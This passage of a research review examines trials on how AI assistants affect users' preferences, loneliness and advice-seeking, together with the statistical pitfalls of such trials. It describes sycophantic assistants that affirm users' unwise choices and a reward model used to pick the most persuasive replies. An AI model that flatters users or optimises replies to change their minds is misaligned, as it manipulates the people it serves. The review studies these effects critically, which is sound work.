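Kirk and colleagues asked people how likely they were to seek AI companionship in future, on a scale from 0 to 100. Of the outcomes they measured, this is the closest to a preference shift. The question was the same for every group and didn't mention the assigned model. After adjusting for answers given before the trial, people who had used warm models scored 5.8 points higher than people who had used cold ones (95% confidence interval 3.2 to 8.5). The effect of warmth was largest for the moderately warm model, not the warmest. Talking about emotional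 topics instead of politics raised the score by 7.5 points.

In a parallel study, 1,506 people had only one session. About five weeks later, 87% of them answered the question on companionship. A warm model made a difference of only 1.3 points in their answers, which could easily be due to chance. This suggests that repeated conversations matter, but the researchers didn't assign people to the two studies at random.

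The timing also differed, since people in the four-week trial answered just after their last conversation, while people in the other study hadn't talked with the model for a month. So the comparison mixes the effect of twenty conversations with the effect of having had one that day. The researchers could separate the two by asking the four-week group again after a month without the model.

Some of the 5.8-point increase may also come from a change in what people believe about AI, not in what they want. People who had used warm models moved about 5 points towards believing that AI systems are conscious, a shift that didn't appear after a single session. That belief may make them more willing to seek AI companionship. Warm models had no detectable effect on emotional or social health over the month, so better wellbeing is unlikely to explain the increase.

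### Affirmation and where people turn for advice

The warm models were both friendly and flattering. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of affirmation. They randomly assigned 1,364 US adults to three weeks with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or with no AI. All three assistants used the same version of GPT-4o and had the same instructions on tone and format. For the neutral assistant, the researchers used a second model call to remove any remaining validation from the replies.

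People assigned an assistant had 12 conversations with it about personal matters. The researchers chose topics in which the user had done, or was considering, something possibly unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Affirmation differs most from neutral advice in such cases, so the effects may be smaller in ordinary conversation.

Each week, people rated on a seven-point scale how inclined they were to seek personal advice from their assigned assistant and from close friends and family. The preference for friends and family was 0.37 points smaller in the sycophantic group than in the neutral one. This difference appeared early and lasted through all three weeks.

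An effect that builds up slowly would have started small and grown, but one that fades quickly between sessions could produce this pattern. If half of each session's effect remains at the next, the total reaches 94% of its final level after four sessions, which was one week of the trial. Alternatively, people may have decided in the first few days that the sycophantic assistant was a good listener and kept that opinion.

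That second possibility wouldn't require any change in preferences. The weekly question was about the participant's own chatbot, so someone who had always wanted an affirming adviser would give the sycophantic assistant a high score from the start. Many people seem to start with this preference. In a separate experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three assistants, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one.

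The survey before the trial asked about "an AI chatbot" in general, so the researchers left it out of their main analysis, though including it led to the same conclusion. Random assignment makes the comparison between groups valid without a starting score, but the study has no directly comparable before-and-after scores to measure how much anyone changed.

The result on human relationships is harder to explain by differences between the assistants. People in the sycophantic group were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than people in the neutral group, averaging 5.51 against 5.70 out of 7, though they spent no less time with others. The researchers suggest that effortless understanding from an AI raises the standard by which people judge friends and family, which would make these users slightly harder for other people to please. But the measure was exploratory, and a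 single rating can't distinguish a higher standard from worse interactions. Anchoring vignettes about other people's friendships could help distinguish the two.

The sycophantic assistant's ratings were higher than the neutral assistant's from the start, but most stayed flat or slipped slightly over the three weeks, so they give little sign that its users became easier to please. Only ratings of feeling understood rose, in both groups but faster in the sycophantic one, even though the assistants remembered nothing from earlier conversations. Users may have come to need less from a reply to feel understood, or they may have become better at explaining themselves.

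Kirk and colleagues found the reverse: participants' feelings of being understood and connected fell by 1.7 points out of 100 each week. Kirk and colleagues used a different model, asked weekly instead of after each session, and had half their participants debate policy. The studies differ in so many ways that we can't safely assume either trend holds for users in general.

The no-AI group is of limited use as a comparison. Its members completed only the surveys at the beginning and end, and they had no assigned chatbot to compare with their friends, so they couldn't answer the weekly question on advice. They also had much less to do. About 10% of them failed to complete both surveys, while 15.7% of people with an assistant failed to complete all 12 sessions. The main findings all compare the sycophantic group with the neutral one.

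### The 28-day ChatGPT trial and the people it lost

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the main results of the 28-day trial that OpenAI ran with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The researchers randomly assigned people to use text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and also assigned them topics of conversation.

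By the end, participants were slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less with other people. Because no group went without ChatGPT, the time of year could explain both changes. People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended up lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, but they chose how long to talk. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, barely above the required five.

After adjusting for how long people used the assistant, both voice groups were less lonely and less dependent than the text group. But this adjustment creates a problem, because the medium affected how long people used the assistant. The text group averaged 4.35 minutes a day and the expressive-voice group 6.16. Comparing people who each spent six minutes a day therefore means comparing unusually keen text users with ordinary voice users, and keen users may be more dependent to begin with.

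Fang and colleagues also took their starting measure of dependence after the first week, since people can't depend on a chatbot they haven't used yet. Their main analysis therefore misses any effect that appeared in the first week and then held steady. In the sycophancy trial, the shift towards AI advice appeared early and persisted.

The results that Shi and colleagues reported on whom people would choose for personal issues come from the same trial. Participants could tick more than one option, so the percentages add up to more than 100:

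| Assigned topic | Chose AI, day 1 | Chose AI, day 28 | Chose a person, day 1 | Chose a person, day 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |

With personal topics, choices of AI rose while choices of people fell. This is stronger evidence that participants changed whom they would turn to than a rise in AI choices alone, which could mean they had only added AI as another option. But Fang and colleagues found less emotional dependence after personal conversations than after open-ended ones. Someone can become more willing to take problems to a chatbot without becoming emotionally dependent on it, so a trial that measured only one of these would give a partial picture.

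The groups were already different on day 1. If they were about equal in size, chance would produce starting figures this far apart less than 1% of the time. The difference could still be due to chance, or it could be due to selective dropout. People who disliked discussing their feelings with a chatbot had more reason to leave the personal group than the non-personal one. If they did leave, the starting figure for those who remained in the personal group would have been higher.

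The unequal start doesn't fully explain the result. On day 28, the share choosing AI was 24.2 points higher in the personal group than in the non-personal one. If the initial gap reflects lasting differences between the people in the two groups, subtracting all 11.4 points leaves an effect of 12.8. If the gap was bad luck, regression to the mean would have closed some of it. With a correlation of 0.6, about 6.8 points would have remained, leaving an effect of 17.4. Shi and colleagues controlled for people's initial choice and also found a large difference, with the odds of choosing AI about three times as high after personal conversations (odds ratio 3.03).

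Dropout is a bigger threat to the finding. The researchers enrolled 2,539 people and analysed 981. Of those lost, 628 never completed the first survey, so four weeks of using ChatGPT can't have caused them to drop out. The study lost another 930 later, almost half of those who had completed that survey. The researchers excluded 757 people for missing too many daily tasks or using the chatbot too little, and others for missing surveys or for typing when they should have been speaking.

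These exclusions could select people by how they responded to the assistant. Suppose 327 people in the personal group finished, and another 40 quit because they disliked the intimate conversations. If those 40 had started out as likely as the rest to choose AI, but none would choose it afterwards, including them would cut the group's increase from 11.6 points to about 7. Since the trial lost around 300 people per topic after the first survey, 40 is not an extreme assumption. Similar losses in the non-personal group could offset the bias, but only if people left both groups for similar reasons.

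Neither paper's main outcomes include ratings of ChatGPT's replies over time, so the trial can't show whether ChatGPT users became easier to please. Shi and colleagues looked for features of the conversations that predicted later choices, and found that people whose chatbot validated their feelings more often had higher odds of choosing AI at the end. But people who confide more also receive more validation, so a future trial would need to vary validation at random to test whether it affects those choices.

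### Rising ratings from the same assistant

Of the four trials, *Tailored to you* comes closest to showing that users became easier to please. Participants spent 15 to 20 minutes a day for five consecutive days asking an AI for relationship advice. One group's chatbot had summaries of their earlier conversations, a second group's had a profile based on a survey, and a third group's had no information about them. Of the 1,107 people who finished the first session, 999 finished all five, and the analysis covers 992.

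Ratings of competence and usefulness each rose by 0.14 points per session, or about 0.56 points from the first day to the fifth. Feelings of closeness rose at almost the same rate. Personalisation made no detectable difference to any of these trends. In the group without personalisation, the chatbot was the same system every day and remembered nothing, so improvements in the chatbot can't explain the rise. People dropping out can't explain it either, because the analysis includes only those who finished.

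The researchers attribute the rises to repeated exposure, but the topic also changed daily, and participants may have become better at getting useful advice. Their ratings of the replies' appropriateness stayed flat, so they weren't simply giving higher marks for everything. Every group had the same number of sessions, so the study lacked a group that talked with the chatbot only on the first and fifth days. If such a group's ratings had risen just as much, the three sessions in between would have made little difference.

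After the study, people also found it more acceptable to seek advice, care or friendship from a chatbot, and much more acceptable to share intimate information with one. These views aren't preferences, though, since someone can think it fine for others to befriend a chatbot without wanting to do so herself.

People in the survey group were more comfortable asking human experts for advice than people in the group without personalisation, after allowing for their earlier answers. The memory group showed no such difference. The researchers suggest that a chatbot working from a survey feels more like a machine, and so is a less natural substitute for a person.

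On the first day, people in both personalised groups were less inclined to follow the chatbot's advice than people in the third group, although the memory group's chatbot had nothing to remember yet. Its extra instructions on how to personalise replies probably caused the difference. Investigators should therefore compare the groups' replies before the trial begins and check that they differ only in the intended way.

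### How small a shift a trial can detect

The effects in these trials are mostly modest, so a small trial could easily miss them. Suppose an investigator gives two groups different assistants and asks the same seven-point question before and after, such as whether they would prefer frank or encouraging comments. The smallest difference that the trial has an 80% chance of detecting is approximately:

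smallest detectable difference = 2.8 × *SD* × √(1 − *r*²) × √(2/*n*)

*SD* is the standard deviation of people's answers, *r* is the correlation between their answers on the two dates, and *n* is the number of people in each group. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84, which gives the 80% chance of detection. The formula includes *r* because the investigator uses each person's first answer to predict the second, which removes much of the ordinary variation between people.

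With a standard deviation of 1.5, a correlation of 0.7 and 500 people per group:

2.8 × 1.5 × 0.714 × 0.063 = 0.19

So the trial can detect a shift of about 0.2 points. Other group sizes and correlations give:

| People per group | No first answer | *r* = 0.55 | *r* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 500 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| 2,000 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.09 |

A correlation of 0.7 is plausible but not guaranteed. For the scales that Fang and colleagues used, the regression coefficients linking first and last scores ranged from 0.72 to 0.88. In *Tailored to you*, they ranged from 0.55 to 0.78 for attitudes towards advice and chatbots, over only five days. These coefficients roughly equal correlations if the spread of answers stays the same. The correlation will probably be lower over six months, but even at 0.55 the trial could detect a difference as small as 0.22 points.

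The same formula helps in judging published results. The sycophancy trial had about 340 people per group. Based on its reported effect sizes, a trial that size has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 0.42 points on the advice question and 0.20 on social satisfaction, if the analysis doesn't use people's first answers. The trial found differences of 0.37 and 0.19. Both are worth trying to replicate, but effects that only just reach statistical significance tend to be overestimates.

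Comparing different kinds of users takes far more people. With 250 new and 250 experienced users in each group, the smallest detectable difference between their shifts is 0.38 points, double the smallest detectable shift for all users together. A large shift in a small minority is even harder to detect. If an assistant moves 2% of its users by 2 points and has no effect on the rest, the average shift is 0.04 points, and detecting it takes about 11,000 people per group. Investigators who suspect that an assistant exploits a few vulnerable users would do better to recruit such people specifically.

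Investigators must also allow for dropout. To finish with 500 people per group, they would need to start with about 600 if they lose 16%, as in the sycophancy trial's AI groups, and about 970 if they lose people as fast as the ChatGPT trial did after its first survey. Recruiting more people makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias that arises if the people who leave are those who dislike their assistant. It is better to pay participants to answer the final survey even if they have stopped using the assistant, and to analyse everyone in their original group.

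## Comparing users with people who stop or never start

The four trials lasted days or weeks, but many people have now used assistants for years. An investigator can study these established users by paying a randomly chosen group to stop for a while and comparing them with others who carry on. Repeated surveys of users and non-users can track changes over much longer periods, but people decide for themselves whether to use an assistant, so the two groups may differ from the outset.

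### What a break can and can't detect

An abstention experiment shows which effects of an assistant reverse when people stop using it. In the invented example of the woman who judges comments on her writing, six months with the assistant shifted her choices by 3 pairs compared with no AI. Suppose she would pick 8 encouraging comments if she kept using it, but picks 7 after a two-week break. The experiment detects that difference of 1 pair but misses the other 2 pairs of the shift, because they remain after the break.

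If a break has no effect on what people want, the assistant may never have changed their preferences, or it may have changed them in a way that lasts. An abstention experiment can't distinguish between these cases, although a lasting change would matter more.

A break can also have effects of its own, so the effect of stopping isn't simply the opposite of the effect of starting. Someone who has forgotten how to plan a trip without help may find two weeks without an assistant stressful, even though planning trips was easy before she had one.

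### Two weeks without AI

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 625 people in the US who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned 306 of them to avoid all AI assistants for 14 days and a control group of 319 to do so for one day. The one-day break made it harder for the control group to guess the study's purpose. Dora Zhao told Dolan (*A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing*, 2026) that many earlier experiments had people start using AI, whereas her team wanted to know what sustained use does.

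A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages from any device. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and only 3.2% of the conversations collected were about relationships or personal reflection.

| Outcome | Two-week group compared with one-day group, in standard deviations | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | 0.028 |
| Social support | +0.10 | 0.015 |
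| In-person interaction | +0.18 | 0.019 |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14 | 0.053 |
| Daily time spent working | −0.05 | 0.576 |
| Loneliness two weeks after the break | −0.16 | 0.016 |

The drop in loneliness was small, at 0.10 standard deviations, which would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. The researchers had planned the sample to detect an effect three times as large. They also changed their main statistical model after registering the study, though a check closer to the original plan gave similar estimates. The groups didn't differ significantly in average time spent socialising over the two weeks, but the gap between them widened by 0.024 standard deviations a day.

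In the two-week group, 85.9% completed the survey at the end of the break, compared with 74.3% of the control group, perhaps because the two-week group could earn an $80 bonus and the control group only $5.71. If the control group had matched that rate, about 37 more of its members would have finished. To cancel out the difference in loneliness, those 37 would need to have become less lonely by roughly 0.7 standard deviations more than the control members who finished, which is possible but would require dropout to be strongly related to changes in loneliness.

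The lower loneliness two weeks after the break is harder to interpret. People in the two-week group reported still spending 0.43 standard deviations less time with AI than the control group. But among the 326 participants who shared their ChatGPT usage data, the groups didn't differ significantly in their use. The estimate for time spent is too imprecise to rule out a fall as large as the one people reported.

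If use did return to normal, something other than current use must have kept loneliness down, such as friendships people revived during the break. Alternatively, people who had just given up AI for two weeks may have come to see themselves as lighter users with fuller social lives, and answered accordingly. Loneliness was also self-reported, and everyone knew how long they had gone without AI.

The break reduced loneliness more among people with older ChatGPT accounts, as one would expect if an assistant's effects build up over time. But people who used AI for more hours a day didn't benefit more, and early adopters may differ from later ones in other ways.

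Zhao and colleagues measured whom people spent time with, but not whom they preferred to consult. In written answers, 7.7% of the two-week group described turning to people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI. Someone who asks her brother for a recipe because the assistant is blocked may still prefer to ask the assistant. The sample also left out anyone who wouldn't give up AI for $40 a week, and those users' preferences may have changed most.

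### Three weeks with a companion or with word games

To measure the effect of first exposure, researchers need people to start using an assistant while a similar group does something else. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing online word games. Among the 155 who finished, the 78 chatbot users and 77 game players didn't differ significantly in loneliness or social health.

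With groups of this size, a simple comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.45 standard deviations. The trial would therefore probably have missed an effect as small as the one Zhao and colleagues found, so the two results don't conflict.

The groups did differ on one measure, which asked participants to rate from 1 to 5 how much they wanted someone to talk to, support and company "right now". The chatbot group averaged 1.95 on day 7 and 1.94 on day 14, compared with 1.46 and 1.49 in the word-game group. By day 21 there was no significant difference. Guingrich and Graziano interpret this as a desire to connect with other people, but the questions didn't specify whether the company should be human, and they measured a momentary need rather than a lasting preference for one kind of company over another.

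Four weeks after the trial, 130 participants answered a follow-up survey. In the chatbot group, 22% said they had kept using Replika after the study, while 62% of the other group said they had kept playing the word games. Three weeks of using the chatbot therefore didn't give most people a strong urge to continue. However, the survey results compare the appeal of two activities and don't show whether either changed what people wanted. People who seek out a companion might also respond differently from people who are paid to try one.

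People who saw Replika as more humanlike also reported that it had affected their relationships more (correlation 0.52). The same correlation was 0.33 among people playing word games, so part of it may exist because some people give higher answers to every question, rather than because seeing a chatbot as human makes it more influential.

The comparison also depends on what people do instead of using a chatbot. Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* describes a trial in which university students interacted with a supportive chatbot, interacted with a randomly chosen student or wrote a journal. Loneliness fell most among those paired with another student, and the chatbot reduced it no more than the journal did. The researchers caution in UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* that this doesn't show that chatbots make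 people lonelier.

### Whether loneliness or chatbot use comes first

In observational studies, people who confide in chatbots are often worse off in some respect. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower well-being among people with limited social networks who sought emotional support from AI companions. The chatbots may have lowered their well-being, or they may have turned to chatbots because they were already unhappy, which would be *reverse causation*. The same problem applies to preferences. If people who use an assistant heavily prefer encouraging replies, they may have started using it because of that preference.

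Repeated surveys can help show which change comes first. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) followed adults in four countries for a year. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the design. Participants answered up to four surveys, four months apart, about how often they used chatbots for social purposes and how isolated they felt. Of the 2,149 participants, 979 completed all four surveys. In each survey, 26–30% said they had used chatbots socially, so the study included many non-users.

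Researchers often analyse such data with a *cross-lagged model*, which uses each person's answers in one survey to predict her answers in the next:

isolation now = *a* × isolation four months ago + *b* × chatbot use four months ago + error

chatbot use now = *c* × chatbot use four months ago + *d* × isolation four months ago + error

If *b* is above zero, then among equally isolated people, those who used chatbots more tended to be more isolated four months later. If *d* is above zero, greater isolation predicts more chatbot use later.

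Folk and Dunn found that emotional isolation, measured with a single question, predicted later chatbot use, and that chatbot use predicted later isolation. With a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use didn't significantly predict a later loss of connection. They call their analyses exploratory and urge caution.

The order of events rules out some explanations, since feeling isolated in July can't cause chatbot use in March. But a third factor can still cause both. Suppose a woman loses her job in March, starts talking to a chatbot that week, and has lost touch with her colleagues by July. Her chatbot use came before her isolation but didn't cause it. For this reason, Folk and Dunn asked about several major life events. People who had been through a breakup felt less connected four months later but didn't use chatbots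 more, so breakups are unlikely to explain the link. The examples Hedrih lists don't include job loss, and no survey can cover everything that might matter.

Comparing each person with her own average removes stable differences between people, such as shyness, but not the effects of events such as a job loss. Surveys four months apart can also miss faster effects. If a chatbot makes someone lonelier for a week and she then recovers, both surveys may miss the change.

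Noise in the answers can make chatbot use appear to increase isolation when it has no effect. Suppose that people's true isolation never changes, and that it has a correlation of 0.3 with chatbot use because isolated people use chatbots more. A single question measures isolation imperfectly, so chatbot use provides additional information about who is really isolated, and this information appears in the model as an effect of use. If 60% of the variation in answers reflects true isolation, *b* is about 0.10 in standardised units, although the true effect is zero. If 90% does, *b* is about 0.03.

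This could explain why chatbot use predicted later isolation on the single question but not on the broader measure. Elizabeth Dunn offers another explanation in the Association for Psychological Science article. She suggests that emotional isolation changes more readily than a person's general sense of connection, so an effect should appear there first. Asking several questions about emotional isolation in each survey would help decide between the two explanations.

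### A year with Character.AI, and the people who didn't return

*Living with AI Companions* covers a similar length of time but focuses on people who already used companions. The researchers surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform for chatting with AI characters, and 439 of them again about 12 months later. The study compares heavier and lighter users, including 108 people who had stopped by the second survey, but has no group of people who never started.

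People who used chatbots more intensively at the second survey spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. But the researchers measured all three at the same time, so they couldn't make a cross-lagged comparison for the central link. A bad month may lead someone to see fewer friends and use chatbots more. Once the researchers accounted for well-being at the first survey and for later use, the intensity of use at the first survey had no significant link with well-being a year later.

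The researchers also estimated use between the surveys by averaging the two measurements with different weights. Higher use was still associated with lower well-being, but the association weakened as they gave the earlier survey more weight. This check varies the assumed timing of use, so it can't show whether low well-being caused the use.

Only 37.1% of participants returned. Suppose half of those who did prefer talking to a chatbot over talking to a friend. Without assumptions about everyone else, the share of the original sample with that preference could lie anywhere between two extremes:

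lowest possible share = 0.371 × 0.5 + 0.629 × 0 = 19%

highest possible share = 0.371 × 0.5 + 0.629 × 1 = 81%

The figure is lowest if none of the missing people have the preference and highest if all of them do. The range between the two is as wide as the share of people missing, whatever the sample size. An investigator who assumes that between 30% and 70% of the missing people have the preference can narrow the range to 37–63%.

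The extremes seem somewhat unlikely here, because about 704 of the 743 missing people were no longer active on Prolific, the website through which the researchers had recruited them, and people can leave a survey website for reasons unrelated to chatbots. But each standard deviation increase in intensity at the first survey was associated with about 37% lower odds of returning, and each standard deviation increase in well-being with about 27% lower odds. The second survey therefore under-represents the heaviest users.

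Average life satisfaction among Character.AI users in the study fell from 4.99 to 4.41 out of 7, at least partly because the group being averaged changed. The first average covers all 1,182 people and the second only the 439 who returned, and happier people were less likely to return.

To adjust for such differences, the researchers used a method that the economist James Heckman developed. It models who returns as well as the outcome of interest:

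a person returns if: predicted tendency to return + *u* > 0

outcome = predicted outcome + *e*

Here *u* stands for unmeasured influences on returning and *e* for unmeasured influences on the outcome. If the two are correlated, the people who return will have unusual outcomes even after the investigator accounts for everything measured. Someone who returned despite a low predicted chance of doing so probably has a high *u*, so the method makes a larger adjustment for her than for someone who was almost certain to return.

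The adjustment relies on an assumed joint distribution for *u* and *e*, normally a bell-shaped one. It is also much more credible if some measured variable affects whether people return but has no other connection with the outcome. The best candidate in this study is the number of tasks a participant had completed on Prolific, which strongly predicted who returned and which the researchers left out of their models of well-being and social contact. But people who do thousands of online tasks may spend more time at home alone, which would connect the number of tasks with social contact, and the data can't prove that there is no such connection.

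The 331 people who returned and still used chatbots described their relationship with the chatbots in a few keywords at both dates. The number whose descriptions involved companionship rose from 173 to 217, which is the finding closest to a change in what people sought. Because these are the same people, a change in the makeup of the group can't explain the rise. But they had chosen to keep using chatbots, the researchers couldn't track changes to Character.AI itself, and a description of how someone uses a chatbot doesn't show what she would choose if offered an alternative.

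### Adding a measure of preference

Unlike the 28-day ChatGPT trial by Shi and colleagues, none of these studies directly measured which kinds of reply people prefer, or whether they prefer AI to its alternatives.

| Study | What it mainly measured | Closest it came to a preference |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Loneliness, well-being, social contact | How much people used AI after the break |
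| Guingrich and Graziano | Loneliness, social health | Wanting company, and whether people carried on |
| Folk and Dunn | Isolation, social connection | How often people used chatbots socially |
| *Living with AI Companions* | Well-being, social contact | How sorry people would be to lose the chatbots |

An abstention experiment can include a better measure, the payment people would accept to give up a product. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) had people deactivate Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Afterwards they used Facebook less, and the payment they would accept to deactivate it fell by 14%, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Are We Better Off with Less Social Media?* Some may have come to want Facebook less, while others may have learned that they could manage without it, which would be a change in belief.

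Zhao and colleagues offered everyone the same $40 a week, so they know only that each participant would accept that amount. A list of prices gives more information. In *Measuring Social Media Network Effects* (2025), people decided whether they would give up Instagram for a month at each of a list of cash offers. The researchers then picked 1 in 150 respondents at random and carried out one of each person's choices. A similar list for assistants could include offers high enough to attract some of the people who would refuse $40.

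An investigator could use such a list before the break, just after it and again a few months later, and have participants judge an anchor set of saved replies each time. If the price falls after the break but people still choose the same replies, they have probably learned to manage without the assistant, or lost the habit of using it, while their taste in replies has stayed the same. If the price falls and they also go back to choosing frank comments over encouraging ones, while the control group doesn't, that would be much better evidence that using the assistant had sustained their taste for encouragement.

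## Using persuasion experiments to estimate size and duration

The randomised trials of assistants covered so far exposed people to them for four weeks at most. Persuasion experiments are usually shorter, often a single conversation, but they are large, and researchers have followed up with some participants up to ten months later. They therefore provide estimates of how much one conversation persuades people and how much of that effect lasts. An investigator can combine these to estimate what effect repeated conversations might have. The main drawback is that most of these experiments measured political opinions, which depend on beliefs as well as wants.

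### How far one conversation moves people

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), UK adults rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with a language model instructed to persuade them, and then rated the statement again. The experiments covered 19 models and 707 issues, with conversations averaging nine minutes. People who talked with the March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved 11.8 points further towards the side it argued for than people who had no persuasive conversation. The same difference was 10.5 points for GPT-4.5 and 9.1 for Grok-3.

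These effects are large compared with those of human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues and prepared for about eight hours. They moved people 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved people about 14.

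*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments around a Massachusetts ballot measure and elections in the US, Canada and Poland. Dialogues of three to five rounds changed candidate preferences more than political advertising usually does.

The best-known earlier result concerns conspiracy theories. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) analysed 2,044 believers who had talked with GPT-4 Turbo about either their own theory or something unrelated. Talking about the theory reduced belief in it by about 20%. Later experiments support this finding. In *Just the facts*, an experiment with 1,297 people, the effect persisted in most of the eight variations of the dialogue. An experiment with nearly 1,000 people, described in ScienceUpFirst's *Dialogues with large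 language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that it didn't matter whether people thought they were talking with a human or an AI.

### What makes an assistant persuasive

The 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues tested a version of the training that worries critics of assistants. The researchers trained a reward model to predict how much each reply would change the person's mind. At every turn, the assistant wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised the effect of a small Llama model from about 6 points to about 9, as much as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o achieved without it. It added only 0.6 points for commercial models that had already been trained extensively.

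The experiment shows that a developer can predict how replies will change people's minds and select for that effect. It doesn't show that ordinary training makes assistants persuasive, because training on thumbs-up ratings rewards approval rather than changed minds.

The two versions of GPT-4o, which the researchers think are equal in scale, differed by 3.5 points in a direct comparison, so an effect measured for one version may not hold for the next. Personalisation added only 0.4 points on average, though many people expect it to be powerful.

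Information mattered more. Models told to supply facts and evidence moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. In the 2026 experiments, AI replies averaged 294 words and the debaters' replies averaged 54. When the researchers limited the AI's replies to human length and speed, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the AI did no better than debaters with extra coaching.

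This pattern suggests that the experiments mostly changed beliefs, since people who are persuaded by being given many claims, true or false, are probably revising their view of the facts. An assistant could make its users fond of encouragement without making any claims, so what makes a model persuasive about tax policy may have little to do with whether it changes tastes.

### How much remains later

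Much of the effect fades. In one of the 2025 experiments, 36% of the immediate effect remained a month after people's first conversation with GPT-4o, and 42% after their second. About a third of the effect on voters remained after more than a month. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that was either favourable or balanced. The favourable chatbot moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, of which 0.101, or 60%, remained three weeks later.

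The longest follow-up is in the 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, who surveyed 2,782 people again after five to ten months. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect, initially 7.3 points, was no longer detectable.

Conspiracy beliefs are an exception, since Costello and colleagues found that the effect was still there after two months. Someone who drops a belief because of a fact she didn't know has little reason to pick it up again. But people keep hearing new arguments about housing policy, and someone who has developed a taste for a certain kind of reply keeps getting replies from other people. Policy opinions therefore seem a better guide than conspiracy beliefs to how long such a taste would last, though this is a guess.

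### Adding up weekly pushes

Like the daily effects considered earlier, weekly pushes that partly survive build up and then level off. If each week pushes a preference by *p* points and a share *r* of the running total survives to the next week, the total after *n* weeks is:

total = *p* × (1 + *r* + *r*² + … + *r*ⁿ⁻¹) = *p* × (1 − *r*ⁿ)/(1 − *r*)

The total approaches *p*/(1 − *r*). If 40% of a push remains after four weeks, then *r*⁴ = 0.4, so *r* is about 0.8 and the total levels off near 5*p*. If *r* is 0.95, the total levels off at 20*p*.

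The retention rate also determines how long a trial needs to be. At *r* = 0.8, the total reaches 90% of its final level in about ten weeks, so a three-month trial would capture nearly all of it. At *r* = 0.95, reaching 90% takes 45 weeks, and the total would be about 15*p* at the end of a six-month trial.

The follow-ups imply very different values of *r*:

| Experiment | Time until follow-up | Share remaining | Implied weekly *r* | Final total |
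|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), first conversation | 1 month | 36% | 0.775 | 4.4*p* |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), second conversation | 1 month | 42% | 0.805 | 5.1*p* |
| Velez and colleagues, social media | 3 weeks | 60% | 0.844 | 6.4*p* |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) | 10 months (median) | 14% | 0.955 | 22*p* |

If *r* were 0.8 every week, less than 0.01% of the effect would remain after ten months, but 14% did. The experiments used different models and issues, which may explain some of the gap. The more likely explanation is that *r* isn't constant, with part of the effect fading within weeks and the rest lasting much longer.

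The sum still works without a constant *r*. If *s*₁ is the share of a push that remains after one week, *s*₂ the share after two, and so on, then:

total after *n* weeks = *p* × (1 + *s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ₋₁)

Suppose 55% of each push disappears within days and the other 45% shrinks by 2.7% a week. About 40% then remains after four weeks and 14% after ten months, which roughly fits both sets of results. Weekly pushes would add up to about 9*p* after six months and eventually to about 17*p*. An investigator who assumed a constant *r* based only on the one-month figure would predict 5*p*. A follow-up at one month therefore isn't enough to project the effect of a year's use, because most of the long-run total comes from the 45% that fades slowly.

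### Where the sum breaks down

The formula assumes that every week brings an equally strong push in the same direction, that earlier pushes don't weaken later ones, and that the scale has room for the total. For large effects, it can give impossible results. If *r* were 0.95, a weekly push of 10 points on a 100-point scale would level off at 200 points. In reality, someone who has heard the best arguments for a policy will be moved less by hearing them again, and someone who already fully agrees can't move any further.

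Habituation would break the sum in another way. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, the appeal of warm assistants fell as people got used to them. If the push itself weakens like this, so that each week's is a fraction *h* of the last, the total becomes:

total after *n* weeks = *p* × (*h*ⁿ − *r*ⁿ)/(*h* − *r*)

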